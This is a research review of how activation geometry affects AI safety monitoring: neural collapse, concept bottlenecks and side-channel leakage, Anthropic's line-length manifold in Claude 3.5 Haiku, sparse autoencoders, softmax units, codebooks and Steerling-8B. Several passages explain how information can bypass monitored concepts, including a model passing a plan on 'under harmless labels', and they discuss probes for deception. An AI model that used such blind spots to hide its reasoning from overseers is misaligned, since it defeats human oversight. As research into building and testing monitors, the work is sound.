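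Other studies of detection disagree. Masarczyk and colleagues compressed activations by changing the temperature of the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, and also found a trade-off between detection and generalisation. However, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that a penalty for loose clusters made detection slightly worse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The chance that the detector ranked a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one fell from 94.8% to 93.7%, although the classifier became more accurate. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the variation that the detector uses to judge distance. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse causes detectors to miss unfamiliar images with simple geometric structure.

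Collapse can also accompany good transfer. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, found that networks trained on many classes also formed clusters for new classes, which helped them learn those classes from a few examples. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) reports better transfer from networks whose activations were more collapsed on the new task's data. These results are compatible with the findings of Harun and colleagues, who measured collapse on the original classes. Clustering helps with new tasks whose categories match the clusters, and hurts with tasks that depend on differences the clustering has erased.

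Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting deception. An unfamiliar image differs from the training data, but a deceptive statement may use ordinary words about an ordinary subject, and the training data may contain many examples of deception. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss such a statement, and it would flag many honest answers to unusual questions. The evidence from image classifiers concerns whether clustering makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, so detecting deception needs separate tests.

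### A clustered layer for the monitor

If one network can have both clustered and smooth layers, a designer might attach the monitor to a clustered layer and let the model use a smooth one. Whether this helps depends on how the layers connect. In the networks of Harun and colleagues, the classifier takes its input only from the projector, which is the clustered layer, so all the information it uses about an image passes through that layer. But for new tasks they attached a classifier directly to the encoder, so a monitor attached to the projector would be reading a layer that played no part in the new behaviour.

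Placing the two layers side by side creates the same problem within a single task, because the model can send everything through the smooth layer. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", then use only those concepts to predict an answer, such as "cat". The named concepts rarely capture everything the task needs, so many versions add a side channel of unlabelled activations. Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* that these side channels are prone to leakage, because they can also encode information the concepts already contain, and the model may then stop relying on the concepts.

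Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much this happens by replacing the side channel's contents with something that did not depend on the image and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the named concepts contained all the information needed.

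By default, nothing stops a model from relying mainly on the side channel, but training can discourage this. Debot and Marra penalised any difference between the model's answers with and without the side channel. On a dataset of celebrity faces, one model came to depend mainly on named concepts such as grey hair when judging whether a person was young, and its accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead switched off the whole side channel at random during training, so the model had to learn to work without it. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this kind of random removal reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

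The penalty worked less well when the step from concepts to answer was too simple for the task. On digit addition, models with a simple final step were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or readable but very inaccurate. The penalty also applies only to training examples, so a model could still switch to the side channel on an unusual input, which may be when monitoring matters most.

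### Language models

It is safer to put the clustered layer in series, so that the model cannot bypass it. Harun and colleagues lost little by doing this because their classifier only had to assign each image to one of 100 categories. But a language model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), and the right probabilities depend on details of the preceding text.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that this prevents full collapse. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that if the choice between the tokens depends on context, activations within the category must keep a minimum spread. This minimum grows with how much information the context gives about the choice. Abrahao also measured 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variation in a late layer's activations was among contexts that led to the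 same next token, and only 4–12% was between broad categories of token. These shares showed no consistent trend with model size. Forcing the activations into a few tight clusters would probably remove information that the model uses.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports more favourable results across hundreds of language models. Signs of collapse increased with model size and training, and were associated with better generalisation even among models of the same size. Partial collapse may therefore be compatible with good performance, even if complete collapse is not. Neither study tested detection of unfamiliar inputs or transfer to new tasks.

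The closest test of detection used RoBERTa, an older language model that represents text but does not write it. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared the original model with versions they trained further to classify text. In the original model, posts from 20 online discussion groups formed one tight cluster, and the groups' average representations were only 1.5 degrees apart. After further training, these averages were about 90 degrees apart.

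Whether further training helped or hurt detection depended on how the new text differed from the familiar text. When the new text came from a different kind of source, the original model missed at most 1.2% of it with one detection method, at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar text. The retrained versions missed more in every such comparison, though the gap varied widely. On sentence pairs from a test of logical inference, for example, the original model missed none and the best retrained version missed 24.8%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that splitting the single cluster into class clusters left the new text between them, where it was harder to distinguish by distance. When the new text consisted of unfamiliar categories of news from the same source, further training reduced the share missed from 84.5% to 46.5% with another detection method. Separating the familiar classes from one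 another therefore did not always separate them from unfamiliar text.

Uppaal and colleagues did not measure transfer to new tasks. No published study appears to have varied the degree of collapse in a language model and measured both detection and transfer, so the trade-off that Harun and colleagues found in image classifiers remains untested in language models.

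## A quantity a language model stores on a curve: line length

The clusters in an image classifier represent categories, but a language model must also track quantities. One of the most detailed studies of how a model does this is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which a team at Anthropic first published in October 2025. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Claude model, predicts line breaks in text of fixed width.

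Source code, old emails and court rulings often limit each line to a set number of characters. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a number for each token, which doesn't show how many characters the token contains. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

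In one test prompt, the limit was 50 characters per line, and the last line had reached 42 with "element with atomic number 13, also called". Eight characters remained, but "aluminum" and the space before it need nine, so the model should start a new line. When the team changed the atomic number to 50, the next word became "tin", which fits. The team also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

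### How the model counts and compares

The team averaged the model's activation vectors in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, similar to a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe can still predict the count well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't mean the model stores the count on a straight line, because a twisting curve can also rise steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does.

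Attention heads do most of the counting. These parts of a transformer compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match best. Five heads in the first layer count from the previous line break. One attends only to the line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention to the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds to that number times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens.

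Other heads shift their attention at different distances. Each first-layer head moves the activations along a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the second layer raise this to 0.97.

The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads called "boundary heads" then compare the count with the width. Before the heads act, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for an equal width, but their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only about 0.25. A boundary head rotates the curves so that the vector for each count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

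A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters left. The model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the limit. Their summed output traces another curve, mostly in two dimensions, that represents the number of characters left.

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The team drew such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. The errors came partly from the boundary's simplicity and partly from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

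### Testing the explanation

To check that the model uses the curve, the team erased the activation dimensions that hold the count. This greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

A more precise test used the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, the team subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This swap, made within the curve's six dimensions, was enough to change the model's line-breaking. A similar swap on the curve for characters left also changed the prediction.

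The team then used the explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Before any insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it substantially were mostly code symbols, and insertions that drew away more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more.

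These tests are good evidence that the model uses the curve. But the explanation is incomplete, because the team did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open-weight models but did not use interventions to test whether the models use them. The signal was usually strongest a few layers later than in Haiku. It was weak in GPT-2, whose largest version predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m. Both are transformers, and T-Tech suspects that differences in training data explain the gap. If so, an engineer cannot tell from the architecture alone whether a model will represent a given quantity clearly.

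### Why a curve suits a quantity

Attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a high score when the vectors point the same way. If the model stored counts and widths as single numbers, the score would be their product. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50 and 6,750 against a width of 150, although only the line with a width of 50 would be nearly full.

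Now suppose the model places counts and widths around a circle, 1.8 degrees per character. The score for a count and a width is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the two are equal. If a head rotates every count forward by 9 degrees, the score peaks when five characters remain. A count of 45 then scores 1 against a width of 50 and −1 against a width of 150. The same rotation works for every count, so the head needs only one fixed set of weights.

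Nearby counts are hard to tell apart on a single circle, because counts ten characters apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The model can separate them by adding dimensions in which the curve turns faster. The table shows the similarity between counts when the curve combines three circles of equal size that turn at one, three and five times the basic rate.

| Circles | Dimensions | 1 apart | 10 apart | 20 apart | 40 apart |
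|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Basic and five times | 4 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Basic, three and five times | 6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

Neighbouring counts stay close in all three cases. With two circles, counts 40 apart become similar again because the faster circle has completed a full turn. The third circle makes them less similar. A head can still shift every count equally by rotating each circle at its own rate. Haiku's curve is close to this construction, and combinations of such circles capture at most 10% less of its variation than the best possible set of dimensions. Similarity along Haiku's curve also falls and then partly recovers, a pattern that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* calls "ringing".

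The model could also keep 150 counts apart by spacing them along a straight line, but this would require some very long vectors, which transformers handle badly because they repeatedly rescale their activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions instead of six.

### The same curve as a set of bands

The team first noticed the count in the sparse features of a crosscoder they had trained, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its 10 million features responded to position in the line. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one feature that fires between about 35 and 55 characters was active, and so was another that fires between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight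 kinks.

How much a discrete description loses depends on whether it keeps the strength of each feature. Suppose a quantity runs from 1 to 100 and a code sorts it into ten separate bands, such as 1–10 and 11–20. A monitor then has only ten labels to learn, and if it guesses the middle of the band, it will be off by 2.5 on average and by 4.5 at most. But 51 gets the same label as 60 and a different one from 50. If the limit is 65 characters and the next word needs nine, the word fits after 51 characters but not after 60, so a monitor that sees only the label "51–60" can't tell whether the line should break.

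Overlapping features with graded strengths avoid this problem. If features centred on 50 and 60 have strengths of 0.7 and 0.3, their weighted average is 53. A monitor that records only which features are on would lose this detail. Very narrow bands might not help. When the team trained a separate probe for each count on an early layer, the probes were typically off by five characters, so one label per count would suggest more precision than those probes had.

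### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would represent a curve that occupies six dimensions with six features that are always active together, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. They call it shattering when each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and dilution when many overlapping features jointly represent it. In artificial data with known curves and surfaces, capture was best when the autoencoder used about four features at a time. Using fewer led to shattering, and using more led to dilution. The overlapping detectors they found in Llama 3.1 8B were an example of dilution, with many more features than the curves had dimensions.

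Training pushes an autoencoder to split curves into narrower features, because these fire less often and so incur a smaller activity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that as an ideal dictionary becomes extremely wide, its features keep splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature.

This could cause an autoencoder to miss rare concepts, which may include the ones a monitor most needs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of features among concepts. The autoencoder minimises Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss after it receives nᵢ features. A simple on-or-off concept needs only one feature, but the autoencoder can keep adding features to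 a common curve, each reducing the loss slightly. In one simulation with a single such curve, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Michaud and colleagues found that the gains ran out quickly when the points on an artificial shape also varied in strength, as real activations might. In Haiku, dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into very similar bands, which suggests that the larger ones were not splitting it endlessly. However, three features covered roughly the same counts but responded differently to line width, which is another kind of splitting.

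A monitor that relies on feature labels may also miss a quantity that is split across features. The Anthropic team found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood their roles only after testing them on text with known line lengths. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position features in open-weight models often sounded plausible but missed what the features tracked.

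Newer tools are designed to keep the curve whole. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group features into blocks and limit how many blocks are active, but let the features within a block vary together. On artificial mixtures of curves and surfaces, single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the method showed that units known to detect curved lines at different angles all read from one continuous curve. Fel and colleagues tested image models and did not use the blocks to monitor behaviour.

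### Whether harm and honesty come in degrees

Line length is clearly a quantity, but the concepts that matter most to a safety monitor may not be. Some recent evidence suggests that models represent harm in degrees. *The Pain Axis* (2026) measured activations in 25 language models along a direction associated with mistreatment of the model. Neutral messages averaged −0.35 standard deviations, tedious demands +0.05, passive aggression +0.08, and all kinds of mistreatment together +0.43. These averages are consistent with a graded scale, but they could also differ because some categories contain more examples from a separate "severe" cluster. The direction also does not track unkindness alone, since praise averaged −0.10, well above neutral messages.

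In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), activations for harmful requests started near zero along a "harm direction", rose through the middle layers and ended strongly positive. Activations for benign requests showed no steady rise. The pattern held in four families of models. The score along this direction is continuous, but comparing harmful with benign requests doesn't show that worse requests score higher.

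*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) addresses severity more directly, by asking models to compare pairs of harms. The 22 harms it places on a single scale include a ten-minute wait, the loss of a month's income and the deaths of a hundred people. But the scale comes from the models' answers, so their activations might encode severity in another form.

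Honesty may be less like a single quantity than line length is. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of generality, in which some directions in the activations separate true from false statements across many subjects and others do so in only one. A probe trained on the wrong kind of statement can therefore miss a lie completely, however precise it is. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that rewording a question, resampling the answer or adding noise to the activations changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. The paper hypothesizes that deception occupies narrower regions of the activation space than honesty does, which would be closer to separate pockets than to a smooth scale.

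### One coordinate or many labels

A monitor could represent a concept that comes in degrees with many discrete labels or with one coordinate that varies with the quantity. A coordinate preserves order and lets the operator change the alarm threshold without retraining the model. Discrete labels built into the architecture would fix the possible thresholds during training.

A linear probe predicted the character count accurately despite the curve, so a simple probe may be enough to read a quantity. Changing the quantity is harder. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model predicted numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and researchers pushed its activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700. By the time the predicted average reached 500, the predictions had spread out too widely. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread close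 to its usual width. *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise found that curved adjustments to a model's behaviour had a greater advantage over straight-line ones where the activations were more curved.

Finding the right coordinate may be the main difficulty. The Anthropic team began with linear probes and made little progress, because they did not yet know that the model tracks line width separately from the character count. They learned what to look for from the sparse features, and then found a simpler explanation in the curve. They could also label every token automatically by counting characters. Nobody can label degrees of suspicion or deceptive intent that way, so a smooth code for those concepts could exist in a model but be hard to find.

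## Language models given discrete layers: softmax units, codebooks and named concepts

Anyone who wants to monitor a curve in a model's activations has to discover it first. Some researchers have tried to avoid that search by changing the language model so that it learns to represent concepts in separate units or states during training. Softmax linear units, from 2022, weaken any concept that the model spreads over several units. Codebook features, from 2023, replace each activation vector with a few entries from a fixed list. Concept bottlenecks, which Guide Labs built into a model with 8 billion parameters in 2026, give the entries names. All three designs made some concepts easier to find, but they left the model with ways to carry information that a monitor would miss.

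### Softmax linear units

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, a study from Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function in the feedforward layers. Many transformers used GELU, which multiplies each number x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a value between 0 and 1 that depends on that number alone. The team replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, whose multipliers depend on the whole layer and add up to 1:

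SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose a layer of four units receives (4, 0, 0, 0) for one concept and (2, 2, 2, 2) for another. Both vectors have length 4. The layer multiplies the active unit in the first vector by 0.95, giving an output of length 3.79. It multiplies every unit in the second by 0.25, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The concept spread over four units loses three-quarters of its strength, while the concept on a single unit keeps nearly all of it. Training is therefore more likely to give important concepts units of their own.

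Used alone, the function seemed to make units much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the performance loss was greater in larger models. The team fixed this by adding a normalisation step, LayerNorm, directly after the function. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

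The team examined 60 units from each of five softmax models and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated each unit, and marked the unit interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the softmax models' units were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary models. In the 64-layer models the shares were 42% and 33%, a gap that could easily arise by chance with so few units. The team suggested that units in larger models may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no softmax scored about halfway between the softmax and ordinary models of that size, so the softmax may account for only part of the gain.

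The normalisation also made it possible again for concepts to be hidden across several units. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every output the same length. Suppose the model spreads a concept over two of the four units, as (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0), again with length 4. The softmax function shrinks this to (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0), half the length of the output for a concept on one unit. LayerNorm then turns the two-unit output into (1, 1, −1, −1) and the one-unit output into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Both have length 2, so the penalty for spreading is gone before later layers receive the vector. But a person who inspects the units before normalisation, as the team did, sees only weak activity.

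One member of Elhage and colleagues' team sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a unit that responded to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. Even so, the team concluded that the design probably made some concepts easier to read and others harder. They warned that anyone who looked only at the clear units could wrongly believe they had understood everything.

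The team later lost confidence in the readability test too. They explain in a note added to the paper that a unit's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when highly active, and that this is probably a poor guide for designing models. In later research, they tried to address this by examining features across their whole range of activity.

### Activation functions in current models

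The softmax function matched a baseline similar to GPT-3, but many newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, use a stronger activation function called SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums for each unit, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several activation functions in models with equal parameters and computation. SwiGLU reached a prediction loss of 1.636, lower than ReLU's 1.677 and GELU's 1.679.

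A developer could therefore choose between ReLU and GELU based on readability, with almost no loss in performance. Giving up SwiGLU would reduce performance more. In the Anthropic experiments, a difference of 0.01 in loss was equivalent to about 5% of a model's size, so a difference of 0.04 would be equivalent to about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because Shazeer trained different models on a different task. A designer might combine the softmax with SwiGLU's multiplication, but the Anthropic team did not test that.

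### Codebook features

Softmax units still have graded activations, so weak signals can carry hidden concepts. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, removed the gradations by placing a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after each attention head or feedforward layer. The codebook computes the cosine similarity, a·c/(|a||c|), between the activation vector a and every code c, then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes.

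Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and k is 2. The vector (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so the codebook selects the first and third codes and outputs (2, 1). The vectors (6, 2) and (3, 0.5) produce the same output, so the difference between them is lost. With 10,000 codes and k = 8, a codebook can transmit 91 bits at a time, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers.

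Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to models that were already trained, then continued training on the original task. A penalty kept the selected codes close to the activations they replaced. Because selecting a code is a discrete choice, it provides no gradient for training. The training algorithm therefore passes gradients through the selected codes and leaves the other codes unchanged.

The first test used sequences of numbers from an artificial system with 100 states, so the researchers knew what the model had to track. The model's layers had 128 units. When a code for a state fired, that state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single units. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state, which shows that the model used the codes.

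However, these results came from the strictest version, which allowed only one code at a time in each codebook. Only 64% of the state transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 96%, but a monitor would then have to interpret 128 codes together. In the strict version's later layers, more of the codes stood for several states, usually ones that led to similar next tokens. A monitor reading those layers would learn more about the model's next token than about the current state.

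The language models also lost accuracy. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly after further training on the same text.

| Text | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 21 million parameters, ordinary | 59.3 |
| Children's stories | 21 million, codebooks on attention, k = 8 | 57.9 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, ordinary | 50.5 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, codebooks on attention, k = 64 | 48.4 |
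| Wikipedia | 410 million, codebooks on attention, k = 8 | 46.7 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, codebooks on feedforward layers, k = 100 | 42.5 |
| Wikipedia | 160 million, ordinary | 46.8 |

With eight codes per attention head, the larger model was about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. It also generated text at about half its original speed, even with a fast method for finding the nearest codes.

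The researchers could use the codes to steer the model in a simple way. They looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens in a passage, kept those that seemed to represent a topic, and switched them on while the model wrote. When they replaced every code in the affected codebooks, the share of Wikipedia-style texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the share that mentioned video games rose from 2.5% to 75%. Replacing one code per codebook raised the shares only to 47.5% and 55%. The researchers identified topics by keywords, so the test didn't measure whether the model wrote sensibly about them.

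Some of the codes would be hard to monitor. One code for fighting activated on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, so a monitor would have to read the surrounding tokens too. Tamkin and colleagues share the concern that codes may represent matters of degree poorly. They suggest that a model could use several codes for different levels, much as sparse features divide line length into bands. In the version they steered, only the attention heads had codebooks. The feedforward layers still added continuous vectors to the residual stream, so a concept could pass through them without activating any code.

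At the same time, researchers were developing sparse autoencoders, which also produce a list of features. These leave the original model unchanged, whereas adding codebooks produces a new and usually weaker one. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters. The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues gave codebooks had 410 million.

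### How graded concepts leak

People have to work out what a code means after training, whereas a concept bottleneck has named concepts from the start. In image classifiers, information often bypassed those concepts through a side channel. Even without a side channel, information can leak through the concepts' values.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Suppose a model must predict "he" or "she" in sports reports, half about men and half about women, using only the value of this concept. The correct label for the concept is 1 in every report. If the model assigns 0.90 to men's matches and 0.89 to women's, both values clearly indicate sports, and the usual penalty, −ln of the value, is only 0.01 higher for women's matches. But a later layer with large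 enough weights can use the small difference to choose the pronoun reliably, which lowers the prediction loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours encoding gender in the "sports" value. A monitor would correctly read "sports" but have no sign that the value also carried gender.

Rounding both values to 1 stops this leak. The later layer can then predict the pronoun only at chance, and the prediction loss rises by the same 0.69. The accuracy lost by using yes-or-no concepts therefore depends on how much of the information needed for the task is missing from the list. In this example, adding gender to the list would recover the accuracy without a leak, but a list for general text would have to be extremely long.

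Rounding does not prevent every leak. The model could still use one concept to signal another, for example by marking "tennis" as present whenever a report was about a woman. But this would produce plainly wrong labels, which training penalises much more than a shift from 0.90 to 0.89.

### Training yes-or-no units

A yes-or-no unit is hard to train for the same reason a codebook is. Its activation function is a step, which is flat on both sides, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. A steep sigmoid approximates the step, but it also becomes almost flat a short distance from the centre.

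Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, put one S-shaped function inside another:

f(x) = sigmoid(α₁ · tanh(α₀x))

The slope at the centre is α₀α₁/4, while α₀ alone controls how quickly the slope shrinks away from the centre. A small α₀ with a large α₁ therefore gives a sharp step that still has some slope at its edges. With α₀ = 1.5 and α₁ = 5, the function is as steep at the centre as sigmoid(7.5x), but at x = 2 its slope is about 220 times larger. After training, Park and colleagues replace the function with a true step, so every unit outputs exactly 0 or 1.

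They used this function in the last layer before the output of image classifiers, and reported accuracy comparable to or better than that of standard models. This does not show that networks can always use yes-or-no concepts without losing accuracy, because the concepts were learned in training rather than chosen in advance, and an AI system interpreted the units afterwards. The classifier could therefore keep whatever distinctions its task required, but nothing ensured that a concept someone wanted to monitor would have a unit. The experiments also did not include language models, which have to preserve much finer distinctions than those between image categories.

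### Steerling-8B

Language models with concept bottlenecks usually also have an unlabelled part, like the side channels in image classifiers. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement for text generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, and trained the unlabelled part not to duplicate the named concepts. The company Guide Labs applied a similar idea on a larger scale in Steerling-8B, a model that fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing one token at a time.

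Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It divides the final activation vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of vectors, one for each named concept, weighted by strengths between 0 and 1. The second, û, has the same form but covers about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains. Because the output layer only computes weighted sums, an analyst can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of each possible token.

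No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the team grouped the nearly 14 million different tags into about 33,600 subjects. They added smaller sets of labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, bringing the total to 33,732. Another model then applied the labels to the training text. In a small study, people looked at the words most associated with a concept and found a recognisable idea 55% of the time. They rated the automatic names slightly higher than names written by other people (3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5).

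Steerling's concept strengths are graded, so small differences in them can leak extra information. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own strengths with the yes-or-no labels at every step early in training. They did this less often later, because a finished model has to rely on its own predictions, so leakage was still possible in the later steps.

When the model runs normally, the module also lets all the information through, so it isn't a strict bottleneck. It separates labelled from unlabelled information, but the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original vector. Training pushes the model to use the concepts by sometimes removing the residual at random.

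This pressure seems to have worked. In Steerling-8B, named and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to token scores. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, the 87.6% does not show how much passes through the named concepts alone. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the unlabelled ones, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. As with codes or sparse features, someone had to identify these after training, and a concept related to deception could still be unidentified.

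A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if its decisions depend on something else. The exact calculation partly answers this objection, since the concepts do contribute to the output. But it covers only the final step, and the transformer layers before the module could compute a plan and pass on the result under harmless labels. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

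### What Steerling's readability costs

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes models with the module as performing slightly worse, by an amount that does not grow with scale. One reason to expect this is that the same list of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model. The module contains about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The team also found that larger models recognised concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

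The evidence for a fixed penalty is less certain than the summary suggests. The module made up so much of the smallest models that it limited their performance, which exaggerates how quickly the readable models improved with scale, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. For models that write one token at a time, the fitted curves put the lowest achievable loss at 1.19 with the module (90% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.59) and 1.86 without it. These estimates imply that a large enough readable model would outperform an ordinary one, but the first is too uncertain to establish how much the module would affect loss in a very large model.

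Comparisons with other models of similar size are difficult for another reason. The table gives each model's average score on seven benchmarks and its approximate training compute relative to Steerling-8B.

| Model | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 |
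| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scored higher than two models that used twice as much compute, but about 10 points lower than LLaDA, which also used about twice as much and, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens. The models differ in training data, design and compute, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the concept module. They do show that a model with named concepts can perform within the range of open models of its size. All the models in the table are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

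### Harmful requests and deception

The Anthropic team judged whether softmax units had recognisable meanings, and Tamkin and colleagues steered a model towards topics such as football and dragons. Neither group tested whether its design helped a monitor detect deception or harmful intent. Research on concept bottlenecks has come closer to testing this. Sun and colleagues used named concepts to identify harmful text and steer a model away from it, and Guide Labs tested Steerling-8B on harmful requests.

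Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes the second test, which used prompts about subjects such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The researchers either suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers or copied in the pattern of concepts for "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this had a greater effect than training on 10,000 corrective examples, but the model it trained on those examples was a different one, LLaMA-8B. It also does not report how often the same changes make Steerling refuse harmless requests.

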